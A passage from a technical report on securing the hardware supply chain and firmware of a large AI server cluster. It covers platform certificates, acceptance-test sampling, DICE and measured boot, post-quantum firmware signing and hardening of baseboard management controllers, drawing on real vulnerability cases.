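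An agency can still get certificates, support dates and parts lists from a dominant vendor, which needs most of this information for its own purposes and can supply it with little extra work. Several companies build servers around the same accelerators, so an agency can make them compete on delivery records, inspection rights and the security of the BMC. It can also choose between makers of drives, network cards and power supplies.

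Thiergart and colleagues call for compensating measures where the market offers no alternative. For example, if the maker of the power supplies won't publish reference values, the agency could measure the firmware on arrival and use the result as its own baseline. This would reveal later changes but not an alteration made before delivery.

### Seals, labels and custody

On ordinary server purchases, receiving staff often check the packing list, read the serial numbers and see whether the machine starts. SR-5, another control in both baselines, suggests adding tamper-evident packaging and controlled distribution. An intact seal gives no evidence about tampering before it was applied. The delivery record should name everyone who held the servers between the factory and the loading dock, with dates and seal numbers, and the manufacturer should send the seal numbers separately from the shipment.

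A recent smuggling case shows that labels are weak evidence of a server's identity. US prosecutors allege that three people associated with the server maker Supermicro sent AI servers to China and left non-working dummies behind for inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025, about twice as many as in the example cluster. According to Fortune (2026), the dummies were physical replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed a defendant and another person using a hair dryer to remove and reapply serial-number stickers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that the labels came from the real machines, so the serial numbers would have matched the sales records.

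One defendant pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor NVIDIA is a defendant. The inspectors in this case were enforcing export rules rather than accepting a delivery, but the same trick could fool a receiving clerk who counts boxes and reads stickers. Switching the machines on would have exposed these dummies, but detecting substituted parts in a working server requires a better check.

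### Matching each server to its factory record

A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in a particular server. The manufacturer creates it at the factory and ties it to the server's TPM, so that nobody can pass it off as the certificate of another machine. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built a prototype to show how a buyer can use these certificates. NIST published it as SP 1800-34, a voluntary practice guide. The buyer's staff keep the new server on a quarantine network and take four steps:

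1. They obtain the certificate from the server or from the manufacturer's website.
2. They check that its signature leads back to the manufacturer's root certificate.
3. They scan the server, compare its parts with the list, and confirm that the TPM is the one the certificate names.
4. They enter the server in the asset inventory under a unique identifier.

Dell's version stores the certificate in the BMC. The checking tool first uses a challenge to verify that the BMC holds the matching secret key, and compares the parts only if that succeeds. It reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch. The tool works without a network connection, so it suits an isolated cluster.

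To see whether a bad machine would fail, the team gave Intel's tool the factory record of a different computer, and then the wrong certificate. Both checks failed, as they should. But the team changed only the records, not the hardware, and Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that the project was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. The devices were laptops, conventional servers and hard drives, with no accelerators, so the project does not show how well the method works on an AI server.

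The buyer should therefore ask which parts the certificate covers. If it lists the motherboard, memory and drives but omits the accelerators, someone could replace all eight and the server would still pass. Even a listed serial number doesn't prove that the part is genuine, because the scan records whatever number the part reports. The prototype had a stronger check for its Seagate drives. The tool sent each drive a fresh challenge, and the drive signed its answer with a key Seagate had certified. An accelerator with its own identity key can answer the same way.

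The drives also show why the contract should include reference values. Each drive could produce a signed report of its firmware, but the team had to check the report against reference values received privately. Diamond and colleagues say it would be better for the manufacturer to publish these values.

Replacing a part makes the original certificate out of date. The owner can sign a delta certificate, which records the change and refers to the original. In a cluster where hardware fails every day, the operator needs to do this promptly, or genuine mismatches will be hard to find among those caused by replaced parts. An assessor should ask for 1,024 validation results and an explanation of every mismatch.

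### Physical inspection and counterfeits

SR-11, the counterfeit control, requires agencies to report any fakes they find. SR-10, the inspection control, lets the agency choose which components to inspect and when. It might inspect after a change of packaging, factory or seller, for example. Following SP 800-161, Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware before its first use. X-rays are particularly useful for accelerators, because the memory and processor share a package and a visual inspection shows little more than its outside. Buyers can reduce the risk of counterfeits beforehand by restricting bids to approved sellers and manufacturers, and by checking the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, which collects reports of suspected counterfeits.

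The evidence on counterfeits is stronger for other kinds of hardware than for accelerators. In 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which reached military systems. Many of the devices were older models that counterfeiters had altered to look new.

Consumer graphics cards have been faked in a similar way. DLCompare's *Beware of the 'surprisingly cheap' RTX 4090 graphics card* describes a card on which scammers had sanded the markings off an older chip and engraved codes resembling those of the newer one. Misaligned capacitors and unlabelled memory chips showed that it was fake, and the card didn't start.

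The evidence for data-centre accelerators is much thinner. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a participant questions whether two H100 accelerators are genuine because a screw on each has a warranty sticker. One reply recommends attestation to authenticate the chip "to a degree of certainty". The thread shows that buyers can struggle to tell whether a card is genuine, but the stickers do not establish that these cards were fake. Osborne writes that counterfeit chips are entering distribution channels, but that does not show how common they are among data-centre accelerators. In one of the export cases that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors in Houston allege that a US warehouse replaced the markings on genuine NVIDIA hardware with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

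There is even less public evidence of hidden implants. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. An agency should treat counterfeits as an established risk in electronics generally, and a targeted implant as something a capable state could attempt.

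### Acceptance tests

A genuine accelerator can still have a security feature that is faulty or switched off. The SL5 draft therefore calls for the buyer to test a sample before acceptance. This testing falls under SR-5(2), a control enhancement that neither federal baseline includes, so an agency has to add it to the security plan and the contract. The draft specifies three results but not a detailed method. The table lists suggested ways to make each result convincing.

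| Required result | Test | Check on the test itself |
|---|---|---|
| The host cannot read protected memory | An administrator on the host tries to read a known pattern from the accelerator | The same tool can read the pattern when protection is off |
| Attestation verifies | A separate machine sends a fresh random number and checks the signed report | The check fails if someone changes one reference value |
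| The accelerator rejects unsigned firmware | Staff offer it an image with no valid signature | It accepts the manufacturer's signed image |

Without the last column, a reader could mistake a broken test for evidence that a device is secure. For example, a tool that can never read accelerator memory would appear to pass every accelerator.

During the test, the servers should have the settings they will have in service. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment in the host processor. A Blackwell accelerator might therefore pass the memory test in a correctly configured server and still not meet the SL5 draft, which calls for the accelerator to control that isolation itself.

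### How many accelerators to test

If a fraction *p* of the accelerators is faulty, the chance that one chosen at random is sound is 1 − *p*. If the agency tests *n* accelerators chosen at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one faulty accelerator is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Faulty accelerators among the 8,192 | Tests for a 95% chance of catching one | Chance of catching one with 299 tests |
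|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 82) | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% (about 8) | 2,995 | 26% |
| A single one | 7,783 | 3.6% |

(The formula assumes an unlimited supply of accelerators. With exactly eight faulty ones among 8,192, about 2,560 tests would be enough. The last row uses the exact calculation.)

If all 299 accelerators tested pass, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, but the cluster could still contain dozens of faulty ones. This calculation assumes that the test never misses a fault. If it missed one in ten, 332 accelerators would have to pass to give the same confidence.

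The agency should spread its sample across many servers, because a bad batch may fill whole servers. If 1% of the servers contained only bad accelerators, testing one accelerator in each of 299 servers would give a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Testing all eight accelerators in each of 38 servers (304 in total) would be more convenient, but would give only a 32% chance. The agency should choose the units itself after delivery, so that the supplier cannot prepare the ones it expects the agency to test.

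Sampling works for faults that many accelerators share, such as a counterfeit lot or a firmware release that skips the signature check. If a fault affects every accelerator, the first test will find it. If an attacker alters a single accelerator, a sample of 299 has a 96.4% chance of missing it. Even if the sample includes that accelerator, the three acceptance tests may not reveal the change, because a competent attacker would leave the security features working.

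More testing of the same kind does little about this. SR-5 suggests making the attack harder to target by hiding what the equipment is for or buying it through an intermediary, although an order for 1,024 AI servers is hard to disguise. The agency can also assign servers to sensitive work at random after they arrive. Attestation needs no dismantling and software can run it automatically, so the agency can attest all 8,192 accelerators and use samples only for the slower tests.

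## Giving each device an identity and checking its firmware at start-up

Attesting all 8,192 accelerators is worthwhile only if each one holds a signing key that no other device has, and if the reports it signs depend on the firmware it is running. In ordinary servers, a TPM does this for the host. In an AI server, the accelerators, network cards and drives also need an equivalent.

### An identity that a chip cannot lend

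At the factory, each chip receives a random secret, usually stored in fuses that can't be reset once set. Only the chip's first start-up code can read the secret, and that code is in read-only memory (ROM), so nobody can change it. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and never releases the private key. The manufacturer reads out the public key and signs a certificate for it.

With this key, an accelerator can sign a verifier's random number, as the Seagate drives did when the buyer's tool challenged them. A fake device with a copy of the certificate cannot produce the signature. A recording of an earlier answer also fails, because the number is new each time. (The check does not locate the chip, so an impostor could still relay the challenge to a genuine accelerator somewhere else.)

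A manufacturer uses a chain of certificates, in which each certificate's key signs the next, so that it does not have to sign every chip's certificate with its most valuable key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a chain of five certificates. The accelerator supplies a device identity certificate and an attestation certificate, whose key signs the accelerator's reports. NVIDIA's driver on the host supplies the other three, which lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate. An intruder on the host could substitute a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead of the driver's.

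Each accelerator in the example cluster would have two certificates of its own, for a total of 16,384. An assessor should ask where the verifier's copy of the root certificate came from. If staff took it from a server in the cluster, the check relies on the same cluster it is meant to verify.

### Tying the key to the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, makes a device's keys depend on its firmware. The firmware starts in layers, and the device computes a new secret for each one:

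- secret 0 = F(device secret, hash of layer 0)
- secret 1 = F(secret 0, hash of layer 1)
- secret 2 = F(secret 1, hash of layer 2)

F is a one-way function. Anyone who has the inputs can compute the output, but nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the inputs. In a common arrangement, start-up then goes as follows:

1. The ROM code hashes layer 0, the first firmware that can change, and computes secret 0. It then blocks access to the device secret until the next restart.
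2. Layer 0 derives the device's identity key from secret 0. It also hashes layer 1 and computes secret 1.
3. Layer 0 derives an attestation key from secret 1 and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The certificate includes the hash of layer 1.
4. Layer 0 erases secret 0 and the private identity key, then starts layer 1.

If an attacker changes one bit of layer 0, its hash changes, and so do secret 0 and the identity key. The manufacturer's certificate no longer matches the key, so the accelerator fails the next challenge. The altered code cannot recover the old key because the ROM code has already blocked access to the device secret.

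A change to layer 1 doesn't affect the identity key, because layer 0 is intact. The altered layer 1 gets a new attestation key and a valid certificate for it, but the certificate contains the hash of the altered code. A verifier that checks only the signatures would accept this accelerator, so it must also compare the hash with the reference value.

The same mechanism complicates legitimate updates. A new version of layer 0 changes the identity key, so the manufacturer must certify the device again. Designers therefore either keep layer 0 small and seldom change it, or derive the certified key before any changeable firmware enters the calculation.

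### Refusing code and recording code

Secure boot prevents a device from running code without a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of code and lets it run.

An operator needs both secure boot and measured boot. If someone installs old accelerator firmware with a known flaw, secure boot accepts it because its signature is still valid. Measured boot records the firmware's hash, so a verifier can identify the old version and withhold work from the accelerator. But measured boot alone would let unsigned code run, and that code could do damage before anyone read the record.

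Secure boot and attestation also depend on different secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that secure boot needs no secret on the device, only a public key that attackers cannot overwrite. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts it can forge the chip's reports. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can therefore defeat secure boot across a whole product line, while one who extracts the private key from an accelerator compromises that accelerator's identity.

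Administrators can usually switch off the host's secure boot in the BIOS settings. An assessor should ask for signed TPM reports showing the setting on all 1,024 hosts, because a compromised host could display a false setting.

### A three-stage boot, with and without tampering

The TPM keeps measurements in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. It can only extend them, by this rule:

new register = hash(old register joined to measurement)

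The rule is easier to follow with small numbers. Instead of using a real hash, we can join a two-digit register to a two-digit measurement, divide the four-digit result by 97 and keep the remainder. The register starts at 00.

| Stage | Normal measurement | Normal register | Measurement with altered boot loader | Register with altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
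| Boot loader | 34 | 70 | 35 | 71 |
| Operating system kernel | 56 | 72 | 56 | 75 |

The final register value is 75 instead of 72, although the firmware and kernel are unchanged. This value doesn't show which stage was altered, so the host also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the register, and looks for the entry that differs from its reference value.

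The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could try to offset that measurement by recording a false one for the kernel. This works in the toy version, where recording 53 instead of 56 brings the register back to 72. A real TPM uses a hash such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a false measurement that would restore the register.

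Nothing measures the code that takes the first measurement. An attacker who altered this code could make it record the expected values whatever ran afterwards. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes a way to verify where cloud workloads run, notes that this code is typically in firmware. The hardware therefore needs to protect it. Putting it in ROM makes it harder to alter but impossible to patch, which is why Ruiloba Portilla recommends keeping a root of trust as small and simple as possible. Some processors can also start a new chain of measurements after the machine has booted. Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology, measures the launch of the operating system or the software that runs virtual machines.

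The TPM reports its registers by signing them together with a fresh random number from the verifier. *Peacock* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring host firmware, explains that the TPM cannot use its factory identity key for this. It generates a separate attestation key instead, and the verifier must confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. Without this check, another machine's TPM could sign the report.

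### Checking the devices inside the server

On its own, the host's TPM does not cover the firmware of an accelerator or drive. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, provides a common way to check it. One component, usually the host or the BMC, acts as requester and questions the others:

1. The requester and the device agree on a protocol version and a set of algorithms.
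2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain and checks that it leads to a manufacturer's root it already trusts.
3. It sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it.
4. It requests the device's measurements, which the device can also sign with a fresh random number.
5. The two can then set up an encrypted session.

The requester also needs protection, because a compromised BMC could record a pass for a device that failed. The signed evidence should therefore go to a separate verifier.

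*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) presents a prototype that links SPDM to the host's secure boot. The host's UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS, authenticates connected devices during start-up and records the results in protected storage in the TPM, where nobody can erase them. A later TPM report can show whether the firmware checked the devices and whether they passed.

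In the example cluster, each server has eight accelerators, eight network cards, two DPUs and ten drives that could answer SPDM requests, if the operator bought models that support it. Across the cluster, these devices account for 28,672 of the 47,104 firmware images, or 61%. The TPM can cover the BIOS. Most of the remaining images are in the 12,288 power supplies, for which the operator may have to rely on version checks and tight control over updates.

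The amount of data is manageable. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes an NVIDIA report as having 64 measurement records, so a full check of the accelerators produces 524,288 records. Most should repeat the same 64 values, because the accelerators are identical. The verifier also has to check the separate certificate chains that come with NVIDIA's reference files. Supporting several manufacturers adds more work than checking many devices, because each manufacturer has its own root certificate and reference values. Participants at NIST's January 2026 hardware workshop named common terminology and interoperable trust models among their priorities.

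### Open designs for the root of trust

The buyer usually cannot inspect the circuit that holds the keys, but two open-source projects publish designs for this kind of circuit. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. It uses DICE to derive keys. OpenTitan, from Google, the non-profit company lowRISC and others, began as a design for a separate security chip.

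Both designs are published, so outside researchers can examine them for flaws. But publication does not prove that the factory built the published version, and the manufacturer still controls the fuses and the signing keys.

A manufacturer's support for a project is also weak evidence that its accelerators contain the design. A particular NVIDIA accelerator may not contain Caliptra, even though NVIDIA helped to found the project. The first production OpenTitan chips, from Nuvoton, were intended for Chromebooks. A buyer who wants either design should specify in the contract the version and the component that contains it, and should ask for the independent test results. If the manufacturer offers only its own root of trust, the buyer can still require the same functions.

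### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) organise firmware security around three functions. Protection means that a device accepts only authenticated updates and that nothing can bypass the update mechanism. Detection means that the device can identify corrupted firmware or settings, and recovery means that it can restore a good copy. The guidelines are for computers in general and are not themselves a control in either federal baseline.

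Recovering from corrupted firmware matters a great deal in a large cluster, though conventional hardening concentrates on protection. Corrupted firmware can stop a server from starting. If a technician needed an hour to repair each server by hand, 1,024 servers would take one person about 26 working weeks. A server that restores its own firmware from a protected copy avoids most of this work. An assessor should ask for the result of a recovery drill, in which staff deliberately corrupt the firmware of a spare server and time how long it takes to return to service.

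For accelerators, the SL5 draft turns protection and detection into specific controls. The table shows three that neither federal baseline selects.

| Control | What the SL5 draft requires of an accelerator | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7(9), verify the boot process | Check boot integrity from the hardware root of trust and store the measurements for attestation | A signed report from each accelerator after a restart |
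| SI-7(10), protect boot firmware | Accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an intruder fully controls the host | A failed attempt, with full administrator rights, to load altered firmware |
| SC-28(3), protect cryptographic keys | Keep keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot read | The design document or independent test that describes the key storage |

Thiergart and colleagues argue for starting with the firmware because it implements all the other security features, so an attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation and attestation. They also extend SI-7(15), which the high baseline selects, from firmware to all code that runs on the accelerator, including the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic. The extended control is much harder to operate because researchers change this code all the time.

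The gap is narrower for defence and national security systems. According to Thiergart and colleagues, CNSSI 1253 already specifies boot integrity verification for every component that supports it.

### Old firmware and stolen keys

The manufacturer gives each firmware release a security version number to prevent rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old, flawed release. The device stores the lowest number it will accept, often in fuses, and rejects any release with a lower one.

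Raising the minimum firmware version is irreversible when it uses fuses, so the operator could not go back if the new release slowed down training. It is safer to install the release on a few servers and run real jobs on them before raising the minimum across the cluster. Some devices raise it automatically during the update, so the operator should ask the manufacturer beforehand whether theirs do. The recovery copy also needs updating, or a server might try to restore a version that it now rejects.

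A manufacturer can revoke a signing key that has been stolen. A device can store fingerprints of several manufacturer keys, with a fuse to disable each one. If one key is stolen, the manufacturer signs new firmware with another, and an update disables the stolen key. A device may not start if it disables the key that signed its current firmware before installing the replacement. Manufacturers can also revoke device certificates. A cluster with no internet connection cannot query the manufacturer's revocation service, so staff have to import revocation lists regularly.

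These failures have happened on real products.

| Case | What went wrong | Access an attacker needed | What answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI, 2023 | Thieves published the computer maker's private signing keys, including keys for the hardware boot check on more than 100 products | The leaked key and a way to write to the machine's firmware | Restrict firmware writes, compare measurements, and replace boards whose fused key nobody can revoke |
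| BlackLotus, 2023 | Malware got past secure boot with an old, vulnerable Windows boot loader that still had a valid signature | Administrator rights on the host | Install the revocation list that blocks the old boot loader |
| PKfail, 2024 | Manufacturers shipped hundreds of models with a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST", whose private half had leaked | Administrator rights on the host | Replace the test key and check for it on every new server |
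| AMD microcode, 2025 | Google researchers made AMD processors accept microcode, the processor's internal instructions, that AMD had not signed | Administrator rights on the host | Install AMD's fix and have the verifier reject older versions |
| Supermicro BMC, 2025 | The security company Binarly bypassed the signature check on BMC firmware, including an earlier fix | Administrator rights on the BMC | Install the new fix and repeat the rejection test after each update |

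All five cases concern host processors, boards or BMCs. They show how signature checks fail, but not how often the checks in accelerators fail.

These cases also show a limit of the acceptance test in which staff give a device an unsigned image. A server with the PKfail key would reject the image and pass the test, yet anyone with the leaked key could sign an image it would accept. The operator therefore has to check which keys each server trusts as well as whether it enforces signatures. In most of the cases, an attacker first needed administrator rights, so ordinary account controls still prevent many attacks on firmware.

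### Why fused keys are hard to replace

Most of today's chains are signed with RSA or the elliptic-curve method ECDSA, both of which a large enough quantum computer could break. Post-quantum algorithms rest on mathematical problems that cryptographers expect to be hard for such a computer to solve. The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, includes LMS, which the NSA recommends for signing firmware, and ML-DSA, which suits signatures in general.

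| Algorithm | Mathematical basis | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-384 curve | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS, in a typical firmware setting | Hash functions | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

LMS has small keys, and its security depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. But each key can make only a fixed number of signatures, 32,768 in the setting shown. The signer must track which one-time keys within it have been used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge a signature. A manufacturer that signs a few dozen releases a year will never reach the limit, but an accelerator that signed one attestation report a minute would use up its key in less than 23 days, so device identities need something like ML-DSA.

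With ML-DSA, the keys and signatures alone in a chain of five certificates would grow from about 1 KB to 36 KB. This is trivial for a server but could be a problem for a small controller with little memory.

The ROM is the hardest part to change. It contains the code that checks the first signature, and the fuses hold a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key. If the ROM can only check ECDSA signatures, no update can make it check ML-DSA signatures. The manufacturer could add a post-quantum check to a later layer of firmware, but an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures could replace that layer.

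The device secret is easier to keep because it is only a random number that DICE combines with hashes, which quantum computers threaten much less. New firmware could derive an ML-DSA identity key from the same secret. The manufacturer would then have to certify the new key while it could still trust the old one to identify the device.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use, along with the existing concern about quantum computers. The agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so operators may have to replace the hardware. It told operators to list their firmware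 validation mechanisms, put CNSA 2.0 in their purchase requirements, and plan for equipment already in service.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them. Neither the companies nor the NSA's notice named the algorithms. The companies said that the findings are no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

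An operator therefore cannot tell whether the signatures on its accelerators are among those affected. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes a security executive, Keenan Skelly, who said before the companies' statement that nobody had broken RSA. Public evidence neither confirms nor refutes that claim. Skelly's advice about hardware is sounder: "You can't patch your way to post-quantum on that gear."

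In late November, Anthropic published a separate discovery, a quantum method for attacking some of the lattice problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the related standard for exchanging keys. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presents the NSA's notice as following these disclosures, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated to these disclosures.

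Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the lattice method does not break the standards. CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, finds in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the method needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. However, the group expects improvements, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CIRG recommends continuing the transition, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme quick to replace.

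That last recommendation is difficult to follow in ROM, so the practical answer is to build in two signature methods from the start. For example, a chip could require both an ECDSA and an LMS signature on its first layer of firmware, so that an attacker would have to forge both. LMS does not depend on lattices, so the new lattice method does not affect it.

Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. If a civilian agency bought the example cluster in 2027 and ran it for five years, the servers would still be in use after 2030. Before signing the contract, the agency should ask the manufacturer which algorithms each component's ROM can check, because "post-quantum ready" could mean only that the network connections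 support the new algorithms.

For servers already in service, the NSA advises listing the components that cannot change and planning their replacement. In the meantime, the operator can limit who may write firmware and compare measurements after every restart. A forged firmware signature is useful only while a device that accepts it is still running, so retiring that device removes the risk. Encrypted data is different because someone could record it today and read it later if the encryption fails.

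## Securing the controllers and accounts that administer the servers

Most attacks on firmware start with administrator rights. In an AI cluster, several systems besides the host's operating system grant these rights, and some of them control every server at once.

### What each controller can do

A fabric manager is software that configures the switches between accelerators. A cluster orchestrator, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, assigns jobs to servers.

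| Controller | What its administrator can do | Reach in the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Cut the power, change BIOS settings, choose what the server boots from, install firmware | One server and its 8 accelerators |
| DPU | Read, block or redirect unencrypted storage traffic; present remote storage to the host as a local drive | One server |
| Fabric manager | Set routes, switch links off, decide which accelerators may exchange data | From one server to the whole compute network |
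| Cluster orchestrator | Choose which software runs on which host, with what storage and privileges | All 1,024 servers |

Each baseboard management controller (BMC) controls eight accelerators. Staff manage the 1,024 BMCs with a tool that stores the credentials for all of them, or they set the same password on every BMC. Anyone who steals the tool's credentials or the shared password can reach all 8,192 accelerators. For this reason, FAI calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" and recommends treating it as a Tier-0 network. Tier 0 is the industry's term for systems that can take over everything else and so need the strictest protection.

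An intruder can also move from one controller to another. Anyone with administrator rights over the orchestrator can usually start a privileged program on every host. On many servers, that program can create a BMC account through an internal link without a BMC password. The intruder can then use the account to install firmware that survives a reinstallation of the host. Strict rules for BMC logins are therefore of little use if dozens of researchers have full rights over the orchestrator.

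Attackers already target software that manages clusters of GPUs. In November 2026 CISA added a flaw in one such program, GPUStack, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 4 Exploited Flaws to KEV* (2026), published on 10 November, gives a deadline of 12 November.

### The AMI MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers use MegaRAC, BMC software from the US company AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2024-54085. The BMC could treat a request from the network as one from its own host and skip the password check. An attacker with only network access to Redfish, the web interface that management tools use to send commands to the BMC, could create an administrator account.

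According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, such an attacker could then, among other things, install ransomware, alter firmware, damage components with excess voltage or restart the server endlessly. The attacker could also send the restart command to every other BMC on the same management segment, and staff could not stop the restarts.

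Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight accelerators. SecurityWeek adds Lenovo to the affected makers and reports that AMI's BMC software is in millions of devices, including some from NVIDIA, though not every NVIDIA server necessarily had the flaw. *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the affected MegaRAC releases as version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5.

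AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, according to the security company Greenbone. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 25 June, and Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw listed there. Civilian agencies had until 16 July to fix it, 21 days after the listing and 127 days after AMI's release. CISA (2025) notes that Binding Operational Directive 22-01 made this deadline mandatory. CISA's alert names no attackers or victims, so there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against an AI cluster.

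MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* records that CISA also rated the attack as automatable. In a cluster of 1,024 identical servers, a script that spent one second on each would get through them all in 17 minutes.

Defenders need much longer. If each server took 69 minutes, NVIDIA's figure for updating the host side of a DGX B200, staff would have to update three servers at a time, around the clock, to finish in 21 days. A newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04, introduces three-day remediation, according to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*. To finish in three days, staff would have to update 17 servers at a time, which would take 136 accelerators (1.7% of the cluster) out of service. Only an operator that has automated its updates and can find every affected BMC on the first day could do this.

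### Later flaws, and fixes that failed

Even a promptly installed fix may not work. Supermicro needed three attempts to repair the signature check on its BMC firmware. It released the first fix in January 2025, after a researcher at NVIDIA reported the problem. Binarly's researchers bypassed both that fix and the second one. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) found that the third fix, from January 2026, blocks the known attacks and prevents a return to older firmware.

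Ivanov had two remaining concerns. Supermicro still signed the new firmware with the same keys. On one of the two boards tested, the new check also runs inside the BMC's own operating system, so an attacker who already controls that system might be able to bypass it.

The AMI flaw may have a similar history. It closely resembles one that AMI fixed in 2023, but Eclypsium could not determine whether the earlier fix was incomplete or a later change introduced the problem.

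In August 2026, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in BMCs and similar devices from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some of the affected machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had login pages that required no password. A month later, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to MegaRAC (todb, *Lights Out*, 2026). NVIDIA bases the BMCs on its DPUs on OpenBMC, so the operator of the example cluster should ask whether those flaws affect its 2,048 DPUs, which an inventory of only the server boards would miss.

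Eclypsium, Binarly and runZero sell products for finding such problems, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But NVIDIA has no such reason, and it developed nine working exploits in its own study of BMC firmware. CISA also based its listing on evidence of real attacks.

### A separate network for management

When CISA (2023) and the NSA published a voluntary guide, *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, CISA warned that operators often overlook BMC passwords, firmware updates and network segmentation. The guide recommends putting BMCs on an isolated virtual network, limiting which machines can reach them, and patching even unused BMCs, because someone may connect one later.

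A virtual network separates traffic through switch settings, so a mistake in those settings can undo the separation. The example cluster's operator could afford separate equipment, since connecting the 3,072 BMCs would take 64 switches with 48 ports each. With either method, no route should lead from the job, storage or user networks to the management network. Administrators should enter the management network through a single gateway that checks their identity and records their commands.

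The BMCs also do not need to communicate with one another, so the switches can block traffic between them. An intruder on one BMC then cannot directly attack the rest. The operator can limit the damage from a stolen management credential by dividing the cluster into, say, 16 groups of 64 servers, each with its own credentials and management tool. One stolen credential would then give access to 512 accelerators instead of 8,192.

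A BMC's network isolation can fail without anyone noticing. Kerner explains that many servers have a network port that the host and the BMC share. If the BMC's settings reset, the BMC can request an address on whatever network the shared port connects to. The operator should restrict the BMC to its dedicated port, disable any automatic switch to the shared one, and check these settings again after firmware updates and power failures.

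Many organisations have not taken even the basic step of isolating their baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from the internet. runZero found 86,000 BMCs on the public internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. That count covers servers of every kind, and no public figure exists for federal AI clusters.

### Settings on each BMC

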